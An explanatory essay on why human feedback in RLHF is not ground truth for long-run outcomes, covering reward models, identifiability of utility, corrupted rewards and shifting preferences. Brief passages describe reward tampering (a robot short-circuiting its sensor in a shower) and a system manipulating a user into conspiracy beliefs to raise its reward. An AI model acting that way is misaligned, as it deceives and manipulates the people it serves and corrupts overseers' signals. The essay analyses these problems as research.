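# Why human feedback is not ground truth for long-run outcomes, and the problem of the unobserved utility function

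## How human judgments become a training target, and what ground truth would require

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. People compare samples of a system's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A second network learns to predict their picks, and training then adjusts the system to score well with that network. The method became widely known when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and developers have since applied it, or a similar method, to most leading chat models.

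The judge who does the picking decides immediately, but much of what people ask AI systems for, such as investment advice or a plan for a new hospital, turns out well or badly only later. Whether the judge's verdict can count as ground truth (a measure that settles whether something is good and that people use to check other measures) depends on how training uses the verdict and on what ground truth requires.

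### From comparisons to a trained system

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Somebody has to supply the reward function, the rule that determines each reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is not clear how to write a reward function in terms of sensor readings for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg.

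Hand-written reward functions can get even simple comparisons wrong. In his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the computer scientist Brad Knox went through nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of them gave a higher total reward to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost any human observer would correctly prefer the parked car, which is a large part of the case for using human judgment.

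Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted in a simulated world. Software cut its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and showed them in pairs to contractors, who typically took three to five seconds to pick the better clip, call the two equal, or say they could not tell. A network called the reward model learned from these answers to assign rewards, and the policy trained on those rewards. The contractors then compared clips of the changed behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

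Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the recipe to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), producing InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers that GPT-3 was trained to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained to predict the rankings. The last step involved no humans. The language model answered prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the imitation stage.

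The training worked well by the standard the team had chosen, which was contractors' preferences. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The training also reduced the rate of invented material from 41% to 21% on tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt.

Developers have since expanded this recipe. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as one of several training stages, alongside training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Other AI models now also supply some of the comparisons, but the leading developers do not publish what proportion.

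### The comparison formula

A comparison tells the reward model only that one thing beat another. To get from there to numbers, the method assumes a particular link between rewards and choices. Call the total reward along a stretch of behaviour its return. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(return of A − return of B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a return of 3 and clip B a return of 1. The difference is 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts an 88% chance that a judge will choose A. If the returns were equal, it would predict 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

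Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. If the model gave A a probability of about 0.88, the penalty is about 0.13 when the judge picks A and 2.13 when the judge picks B. In the second case, training adjusts the model to raise B's reward relative to A's. Over thousands of choices, this process arrives at the rewards that make the whole record most probable.

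The formula uses only the difference between returns. Returns of 103 and 101 yield the same 88%, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. Even unlimited choices can leave more than the zero point of a person's utility undetermined. The formula also predicts few mistakes when the gap between returns is wide, but people make mistakes on easy cases too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

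A less obvious assumption is that judges choose between clips by the reward collected within each one. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question this with an example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall, and the clip stops just before the impact. In the other, the car swerves to avoid a likely crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before anything bad happens, but most people would prefer the second because they consider where each car is about to end up.

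### Reward, return, value and utility in a flood plan

The car clips show the difference between what has happened so far and what is coming, which matters more the longer the outcome takes to arrive. In a hypothetical case, a river town asks an AI assistant for a 20-year flood-defence plan, and the town's officials rate the plan the same week the assistant writes it.

The trajectory is everything that then happens, including the building work, the rain, the repairs and any floods. A simple reward function might count the money the town spends or loses each year. Under a solid plan, the town pays 10 million in the first year for a high embankment and 1 million a year afterwards to maintain it, and the embankment holds. Under a cheap plan, it pays 4 million in the first year and nothing more, with an even chance that one flood in the following 19 years does 60 million of damage.

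| | Solid plan | Cheap plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in year 1 | −10 | −4 |
| Value at the end of year 1 | −19 | −30 |
| Return over 20 years | −29 | −4 or −64, on average −34 |

After one year the cheap plan is ahead by 6 million. The value of a situation is the return to expect from there onward, given how people will act from then on, and on value the solid plan leads by 11 million. Nobody can read value off the town's accounts at the end of year one. Someone has to forecast it. (Lambert warns that papers on RLHF also use "value" for a moral principle, often without marking the switch.)

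Utility is the ranking of whole 20-year histories, including how much better one is than another, that follows from what the townspeople need and care about. Money is a small part of it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list what the utility of a car journey depends on, including progress, fuel, pedestrians, the law and the climate, with a weighting that differs between groups of stakeholders. They also report finding no research on how to measure how well a utility function fits those stakeholders' interests. A flood plan is surely no easier, because it affects the families who would have to move, the farms downstream and people who are not yet born.

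The strength of preferences matters, not only their order, because plans have uncertain outcomes. In his lecture, Knox supposes a reward function that gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These outcomes are in the right order, but a drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an average reward of 4, which is higher than the reward for staying parked. No sane passenger would take that drive. A reward function for the town could likewise rank dry years above floods and still give a high average reward to a plan with far too much risk of a breach.

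The officials' rating is none of these four quantities, though training treats it as one of them. In the setup that Ouyang and colleagues used, the model receives a prompt, writes an answer and receives a score, and then the episode ends. Lambert notes that this one-step setup is still the usual one. In training, the flood plan's return is therefore the predicted rating of the document. Events during the 20 years can affect training only through the officials' guesses about them.

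Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the answers. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize developers more generally for collecting preferences before anyone has acted on an answer or checked it.

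### Three conditions for ground truth

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers only methods in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". The phrase describes training accurately, since these methods use no other information about the objective, but it does not follow that the feedback is true.

In their 2017 Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained a learning system on human comparisons and hid the game score from it. They then used the score as a real check on how well the system had learned to play. The backflip had no score, so they could only watch the videos and decide whether the result looked right.

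For a measure to do the job of the Atari score, it has to meet three conditions.

**Ground truth must be right across the whole range where it is used.** Checking it on a few familiar cases is not enough, because training pushes a system towards behaviour that nobody had seen when the human judgments were collected.

Human judgments can serve as ground truth only if their errors are not systematic. Averaging many judgments cancels random errors but not shared ones. If every judge skips the arithmetic, averaging a thousand of them gives a precise but wrong answer. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which shows that they shared some standard but not that the standard was correct. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), a review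 of major RLHF papers found no agreement statistics in most of their methods sections.

**The thing being judged cannot move it, except by being better.** A bathroom scale meets this condition, and a job interview does not.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an experiment on language model ratings that bears on the last two conditions. The researchers instructed models to answer either assertively or hesitantly, then asked paid raters, who did not see the instruction, to mark factual errors. They compared these marks with their own careful annotations of 300 examples for each type of error. The raters missed factual errors overall, which is a systematic mistake, and missed more of them when the text was assertive, so tone alone could change the verdict. Overall quality scores from a separate group of raters also rose with assertiveness, with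 a correlation of 0.68. This correlation is harder to interpret because better answers may simply sound more confident, and the researchers say they cannot tell which influences the other. The error comparison also relies on their own annotations, which they describe as a useful but not unbiased estimate.

Human ratings can still serve as ground truth, depending on the measure and the question people want it to answer.

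| Measure | Right across its range? | No systematic error? | Cannot be moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a chess game | Yes, the rules define it | Yes | Yes, short of cheating |
| Proof checked by computer | Yes, for the statement as written | Yes, barring a bug in the checker | Yes |
| Listener's rating of a joke | Yes, for that listener | Mostly | Mostly, since amusing the listener is the point |
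| Officials' rating of the flood plan | No | No | No |

Chess shows that an outcome can provide ground truth even when it comes late. The effect of a move may not be clear until 50 moves later, but the game ends with an undisputed result. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return equals the probability of winning. A checked proof provides nearly as good a ground truth, although the check doesn't establish that the formal statement captures the question the mathematician had in mind. Software tests are weaker because a program can sometimes pass them without doing what it is supposed to do.

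Human feedback on a joke comes closest to being ground truth. Lambert illustrates this with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Asking which poem is better is unlike asking who the president is, because there is no fact beyond the reader's own response for the reader to get wrong. For a large share of what chat models do, such as tone, style and light entertainment, a rating from the person the answer is for may be as good a standard as exists. A rating from anyone else is a forecast of that person's response. A contractor who rates a joke for a stranger's wedding speech is guessing how a room full of people will react, and Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, who rated answers to other people's prompts, were mostly in that position.

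The officials can probably tell a competent flood plan from a hopeless one, so their ratings are informative. The ratings are unreliable for the harder choice between two competent plans whose results differ in year 15. The officials are likely to make the same errors in that choice, because they use the same flood map and work to the same budget cycle. They also get most of what they know about a plan from the document itself, so a more confidently written document can earn a higher rating for the same embankment.

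The officials' rating can differ from what the plan is worth over 20 years for three reasons. First, they read a document, which may not show a flaw in the soil survey behind it. Second, even if they knew every fact about the plan, they would have to predict two decades of weather, maintenance and politics. Third, even if they knew all the facts and predicted correctly, they might score the plan by its cost before the next election, or value a high embankment for its own sake, rather than judge whether the plan would keep the town dry.

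## The utility function nobody observes

The town cannot measure its own utility the way it measures the river level, so it cannot use that utility to check and correct the officials' ratings. Observers can record what people do and say, including which of two plans they pick, but they have to infer the utility from those records. How much they can infer depends on what they assume about the people.

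### What a reward function has to match

In his lecture, Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned if it ranks outcome distributions in the same order as the human stakeholder. An outcome distribution is a gamble, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward function's ordering formally. A reward function ranks one trajectory above another if the first has a higher return, and one gamble above another if the first has a higher average return.

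This definition is strict because of the gambles. In the earlier example, the returns were 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If p is the chance of arriving safely, driving and parking have equal expected returns when 10p = 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6. Under this reward function, driving is therefore better than parking whenever the chance of success is above about 83%. To match the preferences of a passenger who accepts at most one crash in a million drives, the return for a crash would have to be about −10 million.

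Knox and colleagues ran the same calculation on the nine published driving rewards. Two had correctly ranked the parked car above the crash, but both set the acceptable crash risk too high. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

A crash is clearly a bad outcome, but for most tasks it is much less obvious how outcomes should be ranked. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the true reward function as unknown to the AI system and too complex for its designers to write down. The system instead optimises a proxy for that function, such as a reward model.

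### The best case for comparisons

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data would reveal if there were an unlimited amount of them. For comparisons, the answer is encouraging. Suppose that judges see whole trajectories and choose by the sigmoid formula that reward models normally assume. If enough judges compare A with B, the share who pick A settles at an exact probability P, and the formula then works in reverse:

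return of A − return of B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 88% pick A, the difference in return is about 2. Doing this for every pair gives all the differences, which determine the return function up to a constant. The constant affects neither single comparisons nor the ranking of gambles, so the learned reward function is aligned.

Alignment depends only on the total reward over a history, so the rewards for single steps are not fully determined. For example, a reward function could add a bonus when the town enters some state and subtract it when the town leaves, without changing how any two histories compare.

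The method depends on judges making mistakes. Judges err more often when two outcomes are close in value, so their mistakes reveal how close the outcomes are. A judge who never erred would reveal only the order of the outcomes, and would make the same choices whether a crash was worth −50 or −10 million.

This is a weakness in practice, because mistakes become very rare as the gap widens. Under the formula, judges make about one mistake in 22,000 choices at a gap of 10, and one in 485 million at a gap of 20. For comparison, InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts. Ordinary comparisons are therefore a poor way to measure how bad a disaster is. In theory, questions about gambles work better. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete set of preferences between gambles determines the return function up to a constant and a choice of unit, even if judges never make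 mistakes. But people would have to give consistent answers about one-in-a-million risks.

The favourable result for comparisons needs all of these assumptions:

- Judges see everything that happens in each trajectory.
- There are unlimited comparisons of every pair of trajectories that could occur.
- Every choice follows the formula exactly.
- The judges share one fixed utility, which is a sum of rewards for single steps.
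- The system will act in the same world that the comparisons came from.

The flood plan fails on every one. If judges see only part of a trajectory, several utilities may fit their choices equally well, no matter how many choices they make. Some utilities also can't be broken down into rewards for single steps. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, shows that such rewards can express many orderings of trajectories, but not all.

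Changes in the world cause a different problem. Comparisons don't limit the reward for events that could not have happened where the data came from. Data from watching people act are even more fragile. Suppose that closing a floodgate keeps the market dry half the time, and that someone always closes it. This habit can reveal only the average reward of the two results, which is 5 whether a dry market is worth 10 and a flooded one 0, or the reverse. If new pumps then raise the chance of a dry market to 90%, the average becomes 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on an action's result, the learned average reward for any action could be any number once the odds of its results have changed.

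The sigmoid formula may also describe people poorly. Knox and colleagues found that a formula based on regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, predicts real human preferences better than one based on total reward. According to *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), if people also count the return they expect after a clip ends, fitting the usual formula does not in general produce an aligned reward function. More data would not fix this, because the error comes from how the method interprets the data.

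### Opposite wants behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about a person's wants without assuming any formula. Their "planner" is whatever turns those wants into actions, including skill, bias and error. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the wants and the planner from it.

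Take a resident who carries her furniture upstairs whenever the river rises. At least three accounts fit.

| How she plans | Reward for carrying it up | Reward for leaving it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally: she takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Carries it up |
| Anti-rationally: she takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Carries it up |
| By fixed habit: she carries it up whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Carries it up |

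If an assistant believed the rational account, it would help with the sofa. If it believed the anti-rational account, it would leave the sofa for the river, and if it believed the habit account, it would have no reason to do anything.

The same construction covers everything a person ever does. If the reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else, a rational planner reproduces her whole life. Reversing both the rewards and the planner produces the same life. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows exactly how she would act in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is another action, and an anti-rational speaker who wanted wet furniture would say that she wanted it dry. A judge's choice between two flood plans can be interpreted in the same ways.

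Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's principle that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. The rational account of the sofa feels simpler than the anti-rational one, but the two are about equally simple by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the account. Any account that fits the resident's behaviour can also generate that behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each account in the table adds only a line or two of code to that description, so all three are about as short as an account can be.

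A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, which a record of her behaviour does not show. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changes how much they will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for short programs would then favour the crude accounts over the realistic one.

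They argue for this last step but label it a conjecture. Their result about opposites is firmer. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the correct account and its exact opposite have nearly the same length. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone who already knew the correct account could design a language that expresses it in a single symbol.

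### When the reward signal is wrong

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward directly, so it does not have to infer what people want from their behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when that reward can be wrong. In its model, each state of the world has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the system observes. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The model also covers cases where someone has deceived the supervisor.

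Their first theorem shows that without some limit on the corruption, no policy can guarantee a good result. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the true reward in one world is r, the true reward in the mirror world is 1 − r. Corruption in the mirror world hides this difference, so the system observes the same signals in both worlds and acts the same way.

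Suppose the system collects 70 units of true reward over 100 steps in one world, and therefore 30 in the mirror world. If the best possible total in the original world is 90 and the worst is 10, the best possible total in the mirror world is also 90. The system falls short by 20 in one world and by 60 in the other. For any policy, the two shortfalls add up to the gap between best and worst, here 80, so at least one of them must be 40 or more. Every policy's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half the shortfall of the worst possible policy.

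Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption cuts any link between the signal and the truth. A later theorem of theirs is more troubling because it applies even when corruption is limited to a few states, good states are plentiful and the system can move freely. In the worst case, even a system designed to allow for false signals and maximise the true reward loses nearly all of it. With 100 states where corruption is possible, the loss can average 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. The system settles in the state that looks best, and if that state is corrupt, nothing it observes there will show this.

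The robot can solve this problem by observing a state's reward from other states. Suppose it knows that at most one of two rooms gives false readings. In the kitchen it reads a reward of 0 for the kitchen, and in the shower it reads 1 for the shower. Either reading could be false. But if it can read both rooms' rewards from either room, and gets 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower each time, the readings must be true, because otherwise both rooms would be giving false ones. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, a majority vote among more than 2q viewpoints gives the right answer, as does a single viewpoint known to be safe.

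Officials who rate a flood plan by reading it are like the robot in the shower, because most of their evidence about the plan comes from the plan itself. An independent soil survey would add evidence from outside the document. But majority voting works only when most viewpoints are sound, and a faulty flood map could mislead both the surveyor and the officials. Everitt and colleagues note that a supervisor who is irrational or makes systematic misjudgments probably needs a different analysis.

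### The pointers problem

The results so far assume that the true reward depends on states of the world that an AI system could represent. Wentworth's "pointers problem" puts this in doubt. People value things in their own mental models of the world, such as friends, forests and neighbourhoods, and infer the existence and condition of these things from what they see and hear. A woman wants her friends to be happy, not just to look happy to her. She may hope that a man who went missing ten years ago has had a good life, and never find out. She may also care about strangers whom none of her choices affect, so nobody could infer this from her choices.

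To act on her values, an AI system has to match the things in her model of the world to things in its own. This is sometimes easy. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so almost any good model would include them. In other cases there is no match. Suppose a family opposes the embankment because it would disturb the spirits of ancestors buried in the churchyard. The system's model contains soil, water and households, but no spirits. It could ignore the objection, or translate it into something like respect for the dead, which the family might not accept. It could also plan with the family's model, but that model may also be wrong about the river.

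Language models make part of this easier, because they are trained on a huge amount of human writing and have probably learned fairly well what people mean by "happy" or "neighbourhood". But learning a word's meaning doesn't make that meaning the target of training. When the reward is a judge's verdict, it depends on the judge's estimate of whether people are happy, and that estimate can be wrong.

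People have also found out that things they valued do not exist, and have decided what to care about instead. An AI system could try to revise people's concepts in ways they would endorse, but it would have to learn which revisions those are, and its evidence would again be people's behaviour and answers.

### How far ordinary psychology helps

Yet people work out each other's wants every day and mostly agree. Nobody seriously thinks the woman with the sofa wants it ruined. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as a sensible want and as roughly rational behaviour.

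One such assumption is that people tend to choose what they want. It rules out both the anti-rational account and the pure-habit account, so the reply succeeds against the most extreme alternatives. Reward learning has relied on this assumption from the start, since the sigmoid formula always gives the option with the higher return the higher probability of being chosen.

Researchers can also influence how people choose, instead of only guessing at it. According to UT Austin, where Knox works, his team has shown that it can guide people to form preferences in a particular way, so that an algorithm that assumes they do so interprets their input better.

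The reply is much weaker when two ordinary explanations compete. Suppose two officials both pick the cheap flood plan. On the earlier figures, it costs 4 million, plus 60 million if the flood comes, while the solid plan costs 29 million. One official is an optimist who gives every year equal weight but puts the chance of a flood at 30%, so she expects the cheap plan to cost 22 million. The other is impatient. He accepts the true chance of 50% but gives half weight to all costs after the first year, so by his count the cheap plan costs 19 million and the solid plan 19.5 million.

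Optimism and impatience are both common, so general knowledge of human nature isn't enough to tell these two apart. But they need different help. The optimist would switch to the solid plan if she learned the real odds, while the impatient official already knows them. Asking each of them to estimate the flood risk would show which is which, so it is useful to ask people about their beliefs as well as their preferences.

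Such questions cannot settle whether the impatient official is making a mistake or expressing a value, a point the shared assumptions do not cover. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a study by Slovic and Tversky of a well-known puzzle about gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Ordinary psychology can show that the town wants to stay dry, but not how much it should pay now to prevent a flood in year 15, which is what the choice between two competent plans depends on.

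### Measuring agreement with people's rankings

Since nobody can compare a reward function with utility directly, some researchers compare it with people's rankings. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes pairs that a person has ranked and checks whether the reward function ranks them the same way. When there are no ties, it is

(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

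A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means every pair is reversed. The full formula adjusts for ties, and the pairs can include gambles.

For example, the returns of 10, 0 and −50, together with the earlier drive that had a 10% chance of a crash, give four options and six pairs. The reward function agrees with a sensible passenger on five pairs and disagrees on one, the risky drive against staying parked. The coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. It counts all six pairs equally, even though the one error would put people in hospital.

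The coefficient seems to help engineers design reward functions. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight weights in a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Six saw the coefficient after every change, while the other five saw only the returns of each pair. Systems trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time on average with the coefficient and 20% without it. With such small groups and standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The researchers also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, and these matched or beat the standard method on three simulated tasks.

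In the Lunar Lander study, one of the researchers set the standard of comparison by watching 148 pairs of video clips and picking the better landing in each. That seems good enough when anyone can see whether the craft came down on the pad. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a stricter standard, scoring learned reward functions against a known one on 500 trajectories. This is possible only when researchers already have the correct reward function.

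*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a method for people who do not know their utility function. Users list their objectives, choose a measurable stand-in for each, and set the weights by comparing trajectories. Shi and Knox assume that adequate stand-ins exist, and suggest redefining the objectives if they do not. Minutes and dollars may cover most of what matters in a trip across town, but redefining the objectives of a flood plan could mean leaving out whatever the townspeople value but cannot measure.

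They define a human-aligned reward function as one that matches a given preference ordering, which leaves open whether the ordering is any good. A reward function that reproduced all of the officials' rankings, including those they got wrong because of the flood map, would score a perfect 1 on the coefficient.

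## Whether there is one fixed utility to match

The results so far assume that each person has a definite utility, even if nobody can observe it. If people's answers depend on when someone asks, or if some of their values can't be compared on a common scale, a perfectly aligned reward function may have no definite utility to match.

### Pain as felt and pain as remembered

Psychologists distinguish experienced utility, how good or bad each moment feels at the time, from remembered utility, how good or bad a person later judges the whole episode. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether the two can differ enough to make people choose extra pain.

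In one experiment, 32 male students each held a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds and added 30 more while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. On a scale from 0 to 14, average discomfort after 60 seconds was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, where it fell by 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds. The students then chose which trial to repeat. Although the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, 22 of the 32 chose it. So did 24 of 37 people in a repeat of the experiment without the discomfort scale.

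Kahneman and colleagues favour the explanation that people judge an episode mainly by its worst and last moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In an earlier study they describe, people judged a stranger's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes, and thought the series 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The extra 4 raises the total discomfort from 15 to 19, but it lowers the average of the worst and last ratings from 8 to 6.

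Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried this on 682 patients having a bowel examination. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the ending longer but milder. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9). Over roughly the next five years, 53% of them came back for another examination, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, and it became statistically significant only after adjusting for medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings.

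The trial is good evidence that endings affect memory, but weaker evidence that people prefer more pain. The modified examinations were less than a minute longer on average and their average pain was slightly lower, so the two groups suffered about the same total pain. Remembered pain also correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or pain in the last minutes (0.33), and hardly at all with duration (0.10).

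It is not obvious which kind of utility an AI system should serve. Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake, because they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. But they also note that patients who had experienced both versions of a procedure would generally choose the longer one, and that people usually consider first-hand experience better than a description. They leave open which preference should prevail. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, discusses the moral problem this creates for doctors, who could cause extra pain and leave their patients with a better opinion of the whole episode.

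Ratings that people give after the consequences arrive have the same difficulty. The raters know facts that nobody had earlier, but they are rating a memory. After 20 years, residents of the river town might judge the flood defences by the worst flood and the most recent winter, and give little weight to whether the building work closed the high street for one year or six. This example extrapolates a long way from findings about minutes of pain, and the residents would have records to consult. Still, a system trained on such ratings could be rewarded for a good final year even if the other 19 were no better.

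In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre suggests that this vagueness makes alignment easier. He says he has no precise concept of happiness, so an AI system could match it well enough with any of several reasonable versions. John Wentworth replies with the example of a woman who wants a "flurgle" but isn't sure whether that means a chair, a petunia or a volcano. A petunia may or may not be what she wants. Tyre answers that training would be more like a million rounds of twenty questions than like interpreting a single unclear word. This seems right when more questions can clear up the confusion, but the students in the cold-water study had already answered plenty of questions, and their answers conflicted.

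### Preferences that the system can change

An AI system can also change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving one person several reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. Each reward function scores every possible action, including actions taken while the person is in a different state. The designer therefore has to decide whether to use the scores from the person's earlier state or the later one.

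In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him believe them by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state.

| Bob's state | Reward for leaving him alone | Reward for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that Bob starts in his original state and each step is a day. Over four days, three natural objectives give these totals:

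| Preferences that score each day | Leave him alone | Show the theories every day | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| His initial ones | 40 | −400 | Leaves him alone |
| His current ones, day by day | 40 | 200 | Makes him a believer |
| His final ones | 40 | 400 | Makes him a believer |

Under the current-preferences objective, the theories score −100 on the first day and 100 on every later day. With a horizon of two days, the theories total 0 and leaving him alone totals 20, so the system leaves him alone. With three days, the totals are 100 and 30, so the system starts to influence him. The final-preferences objective favours influence even with a horizon of one day, because it counts only the believer's opinion.

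The initial-preferences objective protects Bob here only because he wasn't yet a believer when the system learned his preferences. If he had been, it would have kept him believing and drawn him back if he ever lost interest. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

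Most readers probably think Bob's original preferences should take priority. Carroll and colleagues then give a second example that is mathematically identical. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to nudge her next time too, even if she objects. Many people would side with her later preferences. Because the two cases have the same mathematics, no rule based only on the rewards and how states change can give the popular answer in both. The right action is unclear even though the designer in this model knows every reward function Bob and Diana could have, so this problem differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's, which was that behaviour does not reveal the reward function.

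Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that people would object to or is far too cautious. One of their proposals lets the system act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every one of the person's reward functions. This rule protects Bob from the conspiracy theories but also prevents the system from ever nudging Diana. They think ordinary RLHF for language models resembles the final-preferences objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

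A sceptic could say that Bob's values never changed, because he always wanted the truth and the system gave him false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues partly agree. They say that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward function, but current methods for learning rewards do not separate the two. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a remedy for such cases, which is to serve the preferences a person would have with better information. This remedy does not cover people who change their values deliberately, for example by practising an art until they appreciate it, or who adapt to whatever is available. Children who grow up behind a high embankment may never miss the view of the river it hides, because they would know the same facts about the river as their grandparents but care about it less.

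### Values without an exchange rate

Even at a single moment, a person may not have a complete ranking of their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good, which they call a preferential gap.

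A small bonus can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. If two options are tied, adding $1,000 to one should make the person prefer it. In the emigration case it probably wouldn't. A utility function cannot represent this, because it must give two options the same number if the person prefers neither, and adding $1,000 to one would then make its number higher.

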